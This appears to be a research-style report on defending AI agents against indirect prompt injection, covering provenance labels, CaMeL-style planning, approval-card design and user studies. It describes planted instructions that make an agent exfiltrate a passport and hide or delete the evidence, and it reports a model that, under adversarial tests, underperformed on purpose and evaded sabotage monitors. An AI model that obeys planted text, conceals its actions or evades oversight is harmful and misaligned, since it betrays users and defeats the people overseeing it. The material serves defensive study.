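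The same breadth helps when the planted line directs the scan to a friend whose mailbox the attacker controls. The attachment and the address are both trusted, but the agent decided to send the email after reading the hotel's message, so the context is untrusted. *SPA* (2026), a system that plans before it acts, includes this context in the label of every step s:

ℓ(s) = pc ⊔ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

The x's are the data used in the step, and pc is the label of the context in which the step runs, including any branch or loop that led to it. A record that follows this rule gives coarse action attribution. It would mark the email to the friend as possibly influenced by an outsider, but it would also mark a harmless thank-you note that way if the agent wrote it after reading the hotel's message.

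### Dropping labels that made no difference

Siddiqui and colleagues reduce label creep by keeping only the labels of inputs that mattered. Their method uses deletion, like ContextCite, but deletes all documents with a given label together. It then measures how much less likely the original output becomes, using perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token of the output, and a lower perplexity means the model assigns the output a higher probability. If deleting the untrusted documents raises perplexity by no more than a tolerance λ, the method treats them as unnecessary. The model then regenerates its output from the remaining documents, and the system returns the new output with the more permissive label.

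Suppose the calendar entry is ten tokens long, and deleting the hotel's message lowers the entry's probability from 90% to 75% (invented figures). The entry's perplexity rises from 1.01 to 1.03, well within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents, so the model writes the entry again without the hotel's message, and the new entry is labeled trusted. For a ten-token passport search whose probability falls from 90% to 1%, perplexity rises from 1.01 to 1.58. This rise exceeds the tolerance, so the search keeps the untrusted label.

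Because perplexity averages over tokens, the method can miss a document's influence on a long call. If the passport search were 100 tokens long, the same fall in probability would raise perplexity only from 1.00 to 1.05, and the method would wrongly treat the hotel's message as unnecessary. Generating the output again without that message limits the damage. The model would no longer see the planted line, so it would probably not search for the passport. Any new output could depend only on documents that the new label allows, so Siddiqui and colleagues can guarantee that the label is safe even when their estimate of influence is wrong, provided that the original labels are correct.

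The experiments used Llama-2 models from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In a synthetic test, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, which gave about 16,000 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combination for 86% of questions with both the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model. Asking the model which documents had mattered worked for only 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one, although Siddiqui and colleagues note that a better prompt might have improved these results.

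A test on news articles was harder. The basic rule gave an unnecessarily restrictive label for 647 of 3,465 questions, and the method corrected 57% of these with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. The agent test had just 40 hand-written conversations. A more permissive label was possible in 20 of them, and the method found it in 17 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger.

An attacker cannot use this method to get a trusted label for text that depends on an untrusted document. But Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the agent less useful by adding distracting material that prevents the system from relaxing any labels. The method also needs extra model calls. With only two labels, it needs one comparison and one rewrite, but in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of documents.

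Researchers are still looking for better ways to measure influence within the model. *GIF* (2026) observes that most current systems track information around the model rather than through it. Its method estimates how sensitive the output is to changes in each part of the input, then applies security policies only to strong dependencies.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this spread by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Garby, Gordon and Sands describe it in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) as a refinement of the dual-LLM pattern. In that pattern, a privileged model plans and issues tool calls without reading untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model that cannot call tools reads the data and returns values.

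CaMeL's privileged model writes its plan as a program. For the mail summary, the program might be:

```
messages = read_unread_mail()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", messages)
show(summary)
```

The privileged model writes these lines from the user's request, before the hotel's message is opened. No line searches the user's files or sends an email, and the planted instruction cannot add one, though it can still change the wording of the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about a program that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar could alter the body of the email but not the recipient, because the program already contains the boss's address.

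An interpreter runs the program and tracks the origin of each value. Suppose the user does ask the agent to send her passport to the address in the hotel's message. The program now has a line for sending email, but the recipient's address comes from an untrusted message. The interpreter can detect this and either refuse the call or ask the user first. An approval prompt could then accurately show her where the address came from.

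An agent cannot plan some tasks in advance, such as completing a to-do list it has not yet read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible system called FIDES. It also hides untrusted results from the planner, but the planner can choose to open one, which marks its context as untrusted. On AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test AttriGuard, FIDES stopped every attack when suitable policies were enforced. With GPT-4o and enforced policies, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner. With the policy checks turned off, its extra mechanisms lowered task completion by 6.3%, and practical attacks became possible again.

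### What CaMeL costs

Published figures for CaMeL vary widely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that CaMeL achieves provable security on 77% of evaluated tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, an adapted version of CaMeL's released code stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59. That result for CaMeL is closer to the 38.0% that He and colleagues measured with Gemini than to the 77%.

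Developers of competing systems produced both of the lower figures, and differences in the tool descriptions may explain part of the gap. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, notes that AgentDojo's default tool descriptions do not specify the output format. Its experiments therefore added full descriptions, as the original CaMeL evaluation did. A test without them would underestimate what CaMeL can do in a well-documented product.

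Garby and colleagues report that turning on the policy checks halves the share of tasks CaMeL completes in AgentDojo's banking suite. Kolluri and colleagues report that deterministic defences reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue, however, that the usual comparison is unfair because the undefended agent effectively gets unlimited human approvals while the defended one gets none, and they propose measures of autonomy that count the approvals.

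*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen and tested it on 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. The runs used about 2.95 million input tokens and 456,000 output tokens, and cost $5.40 in total. The planner accounted for most of the cost because it had to write long plans that covered every state the screen might be in. Adding a check on the structure of web pages raised the total to $11.57.

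Some of the lost usefulness may be recoverable. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on a programming language in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on. They used a proof-checking system to verify the language's security guarantees. On the banking suite, Randori completed about as many tasks with its checks always on as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. They have not yet shown the same result on tasks outside banking.

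### Records compared with estimates

A provenance record works well when the cause of an action lies several steps back, a case where leave-one-out did badly in Chen and colleagues' tests. If the agent reads the hotel's message, searches for a file and then sends an email, the message remains in the email's history however many steps come between them. Rewording the planted line does not remove the message from that history either, whereas the successful attacks on AttriGuard relied on such rewording, replacing a command with a remark.

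However, the record cannot show which message caused the action. If the agent read four messages before it sent the passport, any of them could have influenced it, and so could the user's request. A correct deletion score would single out the hotel's line. With only the record, the user would have to open the messages and find that line herself, which is manageable with four messages but not with two hundred.

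Records also have gaps where tracking stops. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, describes a record as connecting sources, transformations and final actions. An agent that runs a script can break this connection, because the script may download a page or copy a file without using a tracked tool. If the agent later opens the new file, the software may have no record that its contents came from a stranger. Treating every unlabelled file as untrusted closes the gap but brings back much of the label creep.

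Some flows are easy to miss even within a tracked program. Garby and colleagues point out that a value can reveal a secret by staying unchanged, and that CaMeL does not label a change that the program skipped. They also found that ordinary code around CaMeL's tracked interpreter could leak information through repeated attempts. They stress that these gaps do not mean CaMeL is carelessly built, since tracking rarely reaches every part of a system.

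Finally, the record is accurate only if data is labeled correctly when it enters the system, which Siddiqui and colleagues assume. If an attacker takes over a coworker's account, the mail server may label the attacker's message as internal, and every later entry will contain the same error.

### What a user would have to understand

Suppose the approval prompt for the passport email marks the recipient's address as "untrusted". The user needs to know that this label describes the source and doesn't mean the message is malicious. A booking confirmation from a real hotel would have the same label. On a summary or a reply, "untrusted" means only that untrusted text could have influenced it. If she sees the word on every thank-you note, she may reasonably stop noticing it.

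The label "trusted" can also mislead her. Her friend's address is labeled trusted because it comes from her own address book, even if an attacker controls the mailbox. A prompt would falsely reassure her if it showed the labels of the arguments but not of the context in which the agent chose to send the email. She would also have to distinguish integrity from confidentiality, since her passport scan is both trusted and secret.

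Some designs ask the user to change a label. The agent that Kolluri and colleagues built can ask her to endorse an untrusted email, which the system then treats as trusted. In their example, a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items, and one endorsement lets the agent complete them all instead of asking for ten separate approvals. But the user must judge the whole email at once. If an attacker had added an eleventh item and she missed it, the agent could carry it out without asking her again.

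As of April 2026, none of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues surveyed showed users trust labels, though at least one, from Salesforce, used them internally. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the labels and how people think about where data comes from. They argue that effort alone cannot explain it, because companies have not adopted the less demanding designs either. They did not test this explanation on users, and the loss of completed tasks could also have deterred companies. They suggest starting with a simple distinction between trusted and untrusted sources and adding detail as users gain experience. Under the basic rule, though, that distinction would give the thank-you note and the passport email the same label.

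## Tests of the agent's own account of its actions

A user has to learn what a trust label means, but she can understand a sentence from the agent immediately. That sentence may be unreliable, though, because it comes from the model that has just read the attacker's text.

### How planted text reaches the explanation

An agent uses the same history to choose its actions and to write its final reply. In the mail example, that history includes the hotel's message, so the line that prompts the agent to send the passport can also affect what the agent tells the user afterwards. The attacker can ask the agent both to send the passport and to leave this out of its reply. The user might then read an accurate summary of her four messages that doesn't mention the email the agent sent.

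An agent can also mislead the user without being told to hide anything, if it mistakes the planted line for part of the task, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did with the fake policy notice. Even without an attacker, a model may be unable to identify which text influenced it. The Llama-2 models that Siddiqui and colleagues tested could rarely name the right combination of documents. AttriGuard avoids this problem by rerunning the step instead of asking the agent.

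### A competition that rewarded concealment

The largest test of whether an injected agent's reply reveals the attack is a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

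In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The organisers chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's ordinary work, so that the use of an unusual tool would not reveal the attack.

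Two judges scored the attempts. The first was a program that matched the agent's tool calls or screen actions against a target to check whether it had carried out the harmful action. The second was a language model that scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. One criterion was always whether the reply concealed the injection and the harmful action, and some scenarios added others, such as whether it misled the user about what the agent had done. A reply passed if every score was above 7. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the action judge, and two used only the reply judge.

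The overall success rate of attack attempts ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A persistent attacker could still succeed despite a low rate per attempt. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and on Gemini in all 37.

These rates combine the chance of a harmful action with the chance that the reply hides it. For Gemini, about 16% of attempts produced the harmful action, and in about 53% of those the reply hid the action (0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085). The 53% figure matters more for self-explanations.

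| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Harmful actions whose reply also passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | About 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% |

So when these models carried out the harmful action, the reply failed the judge's test in roughly half to three-quarters of cases, even though participants were trying to make it pass. Many of those replies probably contained some clue to the attack. Models that resisted hijacking better did not consistently give more revealing replies. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than the older Nova 1 Premier, but its replies after a harmful action passed the test more often (37.8% against 33.2%).

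A reply with no sign of trouble makes a hijacking less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose that one task in 100 is hijacked and that half of the hijackings are revealed in the reply (the first figure is invented, and the second is close to Gemini's). In 200 tasks, there would be two hijackings, one of them revealed. The other 199 replies would look normal, but one would hide an attack. A normal reply would so lower the chance of a hijacking from 1% to about 0.5%.

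### Limits of the competition

Participants could see the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that most attackers lack. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off filters that normally screen for attacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice. They did not study attacks that develop over several turns.

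Ten of the 13 models ran without their reasoning mode. That doesn't fully explain the failures, because attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran with reasoning on. When the organisers replayed a selection of successful attacks, reasoning modestly lowered the success rate against Kimi K2, an open model, from 35% to 30%. The reply judge did not see the reasoning text, so the competition cannot show whether a user who read it would have noticed the attack.

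The organiser's announcement, Dziemian's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), asks whether attackers can hijack an agent without the user noticing, but no users took part, and only a language model judged the replies. The model had a description of the scenario and of what to look for, so a user reading quickly might miss a clue that it caught. But she might also remember the contract deadline and wonder why it was missing from the summary. Dziemian and colleagues based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data.

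The competition also tested only the final reply, which the user reads after the agent has acted, not an explanation on an approval prompt.

Newer models resist these attacks better. In the replay, 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cites a benchmark on which attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure how often attackers can hijack a model. The Nova results suggest that we can't infer from them how often the model's reply would reveal the hijacking.

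### What reasoning text reveals

Some agents show their reasoning as they work, so a user could in principle read it before the agent makes a harmful tool call. This reasoning may reveal more than the final reply, because the model uses it to work out what to do. However, Dziemian and colleagues note that the leading companies typically don't show users the raw reasoning.

Researchers ask whether reasoning text is faithful, meaning it reflects what drove the output, and whether it is monitorable, meaning it contains enough information for a reviewer to detect misbehaviour. Text can be unfaithful and still monitorable. For example, if an agent is about to send a user's passport because of a planted line, it might write only that it is sending the passport to complete a check-in. That explanation omits the cause, but a user who reads it still learns that her passport is about to be sent.

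The earlier experiment with planted text in listings measured something close to faithfulness, and most models did poorly. Tests in March 2026 of whether models can deliberately shape their reasoning text were more encouraging. Bishop's *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (2026) describes CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that OpenAI used to test 13 reasoning models. The models mostly failed to follow simple instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lower case. A model that cannot keep a given word out of its reasoning would probably also struggle to keep out all mention of a planted instruction. But a model can also leave out an influence without trying to, which the test did not measure.

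Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, said that the model can control its own reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

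OpenAI stresses that its findings on evasion come largely from such adversarial tests, in which it instructs the model to evade monitoring. But the system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports decreases in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the card as saying that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths".

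These evaluations test whether reasoning text reveals the model's own misbehaviour, which is not quite the same as revealing an injection. But an injection that tells the model to conceal an action resembles the adversarial tests, in which the model is also told to hide what it is doing. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injections than its predecessor. Its users may therefore face fewer hijacked actions, but the reasoning text may be less likely to reveal those that remain.

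Models' reasoning could become even harder to read as companies change how the models work. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can do more of their processing without writing it out as text. Several safety experts interviewed in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further and eventually build models whose reasoning people could not read at all.

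### Why imperfect reasoning text can still help

Incomplete reasoning text can still be useful. If it mentions an instruction from the hotel's message, the user has a reason to stop the action. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that a mid-2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors described reasoning text as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents, and that OpenAI credits this kind of monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour.

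The competition supports the same argument for visible replies, since many of them failed the concealment test even under attack. OpenAI continues to monitor Astra's reasoning and runs misalignment monitoring on all external use of the model that involves tools. It has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, monitoring would help most on long, difficult tasks. Forwarding a passport scan takes only a file search and an email, so it may well be simple enough for a model to do without revealing why.

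This evidence comes mostly from automated monitors and researchers, who can examine many runs for patterns. A user sees one run, often only in summary, and doesn't want to spend long on it. Suspicious reasoning is a useful warning to her, but not seeing any is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Checking the agent's claims

Another approach is to treat the explanation as a set of claims and check them. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, July 2026) describes a design for this. Before each tool call, the agent fills in a form that states the action's purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the risk level, and any untrusted content in its context. A server outside the agent compares these entries with the proposed call and with its own records, which include a statement of what the user's request permits.

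For a quantity such as the number of records to export, the check requires

amount in the call ≤ amount the agent claims ≤ amount the request permits

If the user permitted 100 records, the agent claims 50, and the call exports 40, the check passes. If the call exports 80 instead, it contradicts the claim. If the agent claims 200 and the call exports 200, the two match but exceed what the user permitted.

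A clear contradiction leads to denial, and uncertainty or missing information sends the call for review. The server then applies the strictest decision from this check and its existing controls (allow < review < deny). The agent therefore cannot use a persuasive explanation to get approval for an action that the other controls would block.

In the mail example, the server's record would show that the user asked the agent to read and summarise her mail. If the agent claims to be sending an email to complete a check-in, the claim conflicts with that record, and if it claims to be reading mail, the claim conflicts with the call. The server denies the call in both cases. It can also catch an agent that fails to declare that it has read untrusted content. But it cannot verify why the agent chose the call, including whether that content influenced the decision, so Zhu and Wang treat the agent's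 answer about that influence as advisory.

The design depends on an accurate record of the user's wishes. "Summarise my mail" is easy to turn into a list of permitted operations, but a request to complete a to-do list is not.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 136 scenarios they wrote themselves. The design denied all 96 cases with clear contradictions and sent all 32 uncertain or incomplete cases for review. A version that accepted any free-form justification allowed 62.5% of the clear contradictions. Because the same rules defined the right answers, the perfect score shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules would cover what happens in a real product.

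Some models had difficulty filling in the form. In a pilot with four hosted models, the result matched the intended decision in 71 of 96 first attempts. Two of the models succeeded every time, while another often produced forms that the software could not read. After the models received feedback and a second attempt, eight correct results became wrong and only three wrong ones became correct. None of the 64 attempts that called for denial led to approval.

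They also used 12 attack proposals adapted from AgentDojo. Existing controls had already marked all 12 as high-risk and held them for review, so the new check did not stop any additional attacks, but it turned the 12 reviews into denials. This could still help a tired reviewer, because a denied call never reaches her for a decision. The tests included no human participants and no attackers who adapted to the defence. Zhu and Wang disclose a potential competing interest, since their employer also maintains the software framework their design builds on.

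### Building the approval card from the call

The user may still have to decide on tool calls that go to review, so the wording on the screen matters. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested a method called trusted rendering in October. A gateway outside the agent's control receives the tool call and builds the approval card from the call's actual arguments. After the user approves, the gateway executes the stored call, so the agent cannot substitute a different one.

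For the passport email, the card's title would show the recipient's address. Below the title, the card would list passport.pdf as an attachment and include a note that the user had never written to this address before. The card can also include the agent's explanation in a box that is collapsed by default and marked as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 combinations of user task and injection from AgentDojo. A compromised agent described the action the user had requested but submitted the attacker's. They used simple programs, each following a fixed rule, to model the person approving the calls.

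One program compared the information on the screen with the user's task. When the screen showed only the agent's description, 54% of attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% did, all of them through actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking. Kodathala and colleagues describe this program as better than any person, so 3% is a best case.

Another program simulated an approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever the screen showed one. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the trusted card, the same as with the agent's description alone, because the card still contained the agent's text. When the card left that text out, the rate fell to 5%.

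The result follows from how the second program worked, so it does not measure how people behave. It does show that the card works only if the approver decides from the facts on it and not from the agent's explanation. If users tend to believe the explanation, putting it in a box marked "untrusted" may not be enough, and the safest card would omit it. The user would then lose an explanation that is accurate most of the time.

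Language models acting as approvers used the facts they were shown. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 current models 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of the 34 decisions for any model. This result is directly useful because some products already use models as approvers. Measuring how often people would catch the same attacks requires experiments with human reviewers.

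The fuller card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they saw only the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of real message bodies. The models objected to sending the placeholders. Without those cases, the rate would be about 2%, though a card that shows more details still gives an approver more to object to.

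Showing fewer details can also let more attacks through. Another simulated approver, which read only the most prominent fields and sometimes missed a difference, approved 20% of attacks when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it saw the full card. Both figures depend on assumed error rates, but the gap arises because an approver cannot notice a suspicious attachment or an extra recipient that the card does not show.

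Trusted rendering shows the user what the agent is about to do, but not why. If the planted line makes the agent email the passport scan to a friend whose mailbox the attacker controls, the card will correctly show an email to someone she knows, with no warning about a new recipient. To catch the attack, she would have to remember that she had asked only for a summary. With content-only manipulation, such as an omitted fraud alert, she would not see a card.

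## Experiments on whether people catch injected actions

Even when an approval card is accurate, the user still has to remember what she asked for and what the agent did several steps ago. Hossain and colleagues designed a screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to spare her that effort, and tested it on people. It shows her original instruction and the combined effect the pending action would have with the steps before it.

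### Four screens for the same request

Each participant used one of four screens to review requests. These were like the earlier invoice case, in which a vendor's planted note leads the agent to send an auditor raw rows instead of summary totals.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, like a conventional approval prompt. The next added the exact arguments (the tool, the file and the recipient). The chronological log also showed the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done.

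The ledger presented the same facts as the log but arranged them differently. It put the user's instruction at the top, word for word, and showed the history beside a card with the pending transfer. The statement "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" appeared just above the buttons, followed by a sentence saying the agent would send that file to the approved auditor. The ledger also highlighted the two log entries that supported the statement, and the reviewer could open them.

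Hossain and colleagues did not note in the ledger that the request broke the user's rule, because the ledger would then have contained a fact that the log lacked. The ledger's statement provides only data attribution, so the reviewer can't learn from it that the vendor's note prompted the agent to use raw rows.

The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities, 20 for each screen. After two practice trials, each person decided on 12 requests, six harmful and six harmless, for 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of workflows of up to 12 steps.

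| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and higher scores mean that people found the task more demanding.

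People who saw more evidence rejected more harmful requests without rejecting many more harmless ones. Approvals of harmful requests were about 31 points lower with the ledger than with the simplest screen, while approvals of harmless requests were about 6 points lower. Still, reviewers using the ledger approved nearly one in four harmful requests, even though the statement they saw was correct.

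### More evidence or better arrangement

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger. Only the second comparison tests how the information is arranged, because the log and the ledger contain the same facts.

In that comparison, reviewers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for differences between participants, scenarios, task types, workflow lengths and the order of trials. After adjustment, the estimated approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The result favours the ledger but does not establish that it works better than the log, because the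 interval includes no difference and a small increase in unsafe approvals.

The ledger seemed to save time. The median decision took about 5.4 seconds less than with the log, though the interval for this difference (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) just excludes zero. Workload scores were almost the same for both. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the ledger removes some of the work of piecing the history together, but that the reviewer still has to read the evidence.

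The larger effect, from adding information, is hard to interpret. The two simpler screens did not display the user's restriction. Without the words "summary totals only" in mind, a reviewer has little reason to object when raw rows go to an approved auditor. Ordinary users write such restrictions themselves and may remember them, so the study could exaggerate the log's benefit to them. The log also added both the restriction and the history, so the results cannot show which of them helped.

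There are other reasons for caution. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and do not say whether they assigned people to screens at random. With 20 people per screen, a few unusually careful reviewers in one group could noticeably shift the results.

In most kinds of case, reviewers approved unsafe actions less often with the ledger than with the log. For harms visible in the request itself, they approved 7 of 40 with the ledger and 10 of 40 with the log. For harms that depended on earlier steps, they approved 22 of 80 with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. In 12-step workflows, they approved 13 of 60 with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log.

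The exception was a group of cases in which the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too compressed to convey such a chain, and they propose a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. But the approval rate with the ledger (23%) was close to its overall rate, while the rate with the log was well below its usual 32.5%. The ledger may therefore have lost its advantage because people with the log happened to do well on these 30 decisions, rather than because the ledger worked worse than usual.

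### The monitor behind the ledger

In the user study, the researchers made sure the ledger's statements were true, but in a product, software would have to work them out. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this, which keeps a provenance record of the agent's actual tool calls and of which files came from which. Each new file inherits every source of its inputs, much as labels spread under the basic rule described earlier, so report.csv counts as a descendant of the raw rows even if the agent copied only a few of them. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the action's combined effect and compares it with the user's instruction. It then returns "violation", "allowed", or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

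A test of the monitor without participants used 120 scripted points at which an agent was about to break a rule and 120 matching harmless ones. The monitor detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on the harmless cases. It detected 38 of the 40 violations that were visible in the request, but only 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. People in the user study also had more trouble with violations that depended on earlier steps.

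Without the comparison with the user's instruction, the monitor detected only 30 of those 80 violations and raised 15 false alarms instead of five. A general warning about sensitive data would therefore be a poor substitute for that comparison. Without the links between files, the monitor detected 48 of the 80. The full monitor's detections fell to 60 under attacks designed to get past it, and to 51 when the record of the agent's actions had gaps.

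The same monitor can block actions without asking anyone. Two small open models carried out the attacker's goal in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs without blocking, and in 6 and 7 when it blocked both violations and unknowns. With blocking, each model completed four fewer of 120 harmless runs. When the record had gaps, however, blocking every unknown reduced the share of harmless work completed to 76.7%.

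These results raise the question of whether a product should show the ledger to a person at all. If the monitor is confident that an action breaks the user's rule, blocking it looks safer than asking someone who might approve it. Hossain and colleagues accept much of this argument and suggest that software should handle the clear cases and people should decide the unknown ones, with the missing evidence stated on the screen. But the user study did not include unknown cases. It also did not include wrong statements, so it can't show whether reviewers would open the supporting entries and catch the monitor's mistakes.

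### Why twelve decisions cannot show fatigue

Each session in the ledger study lasted about 20 minutes, including the practice trials and a questionnaire, which is too short to show how weeks of approval prompts affect a person's attention. The statistical model adjusts for trial order, but Hossain and colleagues do not report whether people became less careful during the session. Even a clear decline over 12 decisions would be weak evidence of how careful people are by their hundredth or thousandth decision.

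The mix of requests is a greater obstacle, because half of them were harmful and reviewers had a constant reason to stay alert. Suppose that in ordinary use one request in 100 is harmful (an invented figure, and probably a high one). A user who reviewed 12 requests would then have an 89% chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89). She would learn that approving is almost always right, which reviewers in this study could not have learned.

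The ledger's mistakes on harmless requests would also matter more if attacks were rare. If one request in 100 were an attack and people behaved as they did in the study, they would wrongly refuse about 14 harmless requests and have a 76% chance of refusing the attack. Few users would tolerate that for long. They would probably start approving requests more readily, including attacks. Users would also spend longer on every harmless request with the richer screens.

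Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur. Their volunteers judged somebody else's invoices in an invented scenario, with no work of their own waiting and nothing to lose from a wrong decision.

### People who were not looking for an attack

The reviewers in the ledger study knew that their job was to approve or deny requests, but agent users are usually trying to get something else done. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recreated that more typical situation in *Are You Sure?* with 303 people recruited online. Participants worked with an agent on ordinary jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs or replying to emails. They didn't know that the study was about security or that every task included an attack.

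Each person completed three of nine scenarios in a session of about 40 minutes. In the mail scenario, which is close to the passport example, an email instructs the agent to collect personal information from other messages, send it to the attacker, and then delete the email and the reply. In another scenario, invisible text in a CV exaggerates the candidate's qualifications. In a third, the description of a travel tool makes the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare. Li and colleagues ran the agents on GPT-4o, an older model, because the attacks had worked on it 98.9% of the time in preliminary tests.

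Every participant saw one of three warnings. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start of the session | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

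Far fewer people understood what had happened. Only 2.7% correctly described the attack after the opening notice, compared with 17.2% after the interrupting alert. The opening notice was almost equivalent to no warning, since only 24% of the people who received it confirmed seeing it.

The result for the alert is perhaps the most discouraging. It appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and interrupted the participant's work until she acknowledged it, yet three-quarters of the answers from this group reported nothing unusual. Li and colleagues do not say that the alert named the text that had misled the agent, so participants had to find the cause themselves.

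The alert helped more in some tasks than in others. In the cover-letter scenario, a planted instruction made the agent write "Universität" for "University", and the share of people who noticed rose from 6.3% with the opening notice to 40% with the alert. In a web-search scenario with invented citations, it rose from 9.8% to 50%. But it rose only from 9.3% to 15% in the mail scenario and from 7.9% to 15% in the travel scenario. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. It is easier to spot a strange word in a letter than to find out what an agent did with a mailbox, especially after the agent has deleted the evidence.

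This explanation supports attribution. With a line such as "this reply follows an instruction in a message from an outside sender", users would only have to read one sentence to check the action. Li and colleagues recommend giving users provenance they can act on, but none of their three warnings provided it.

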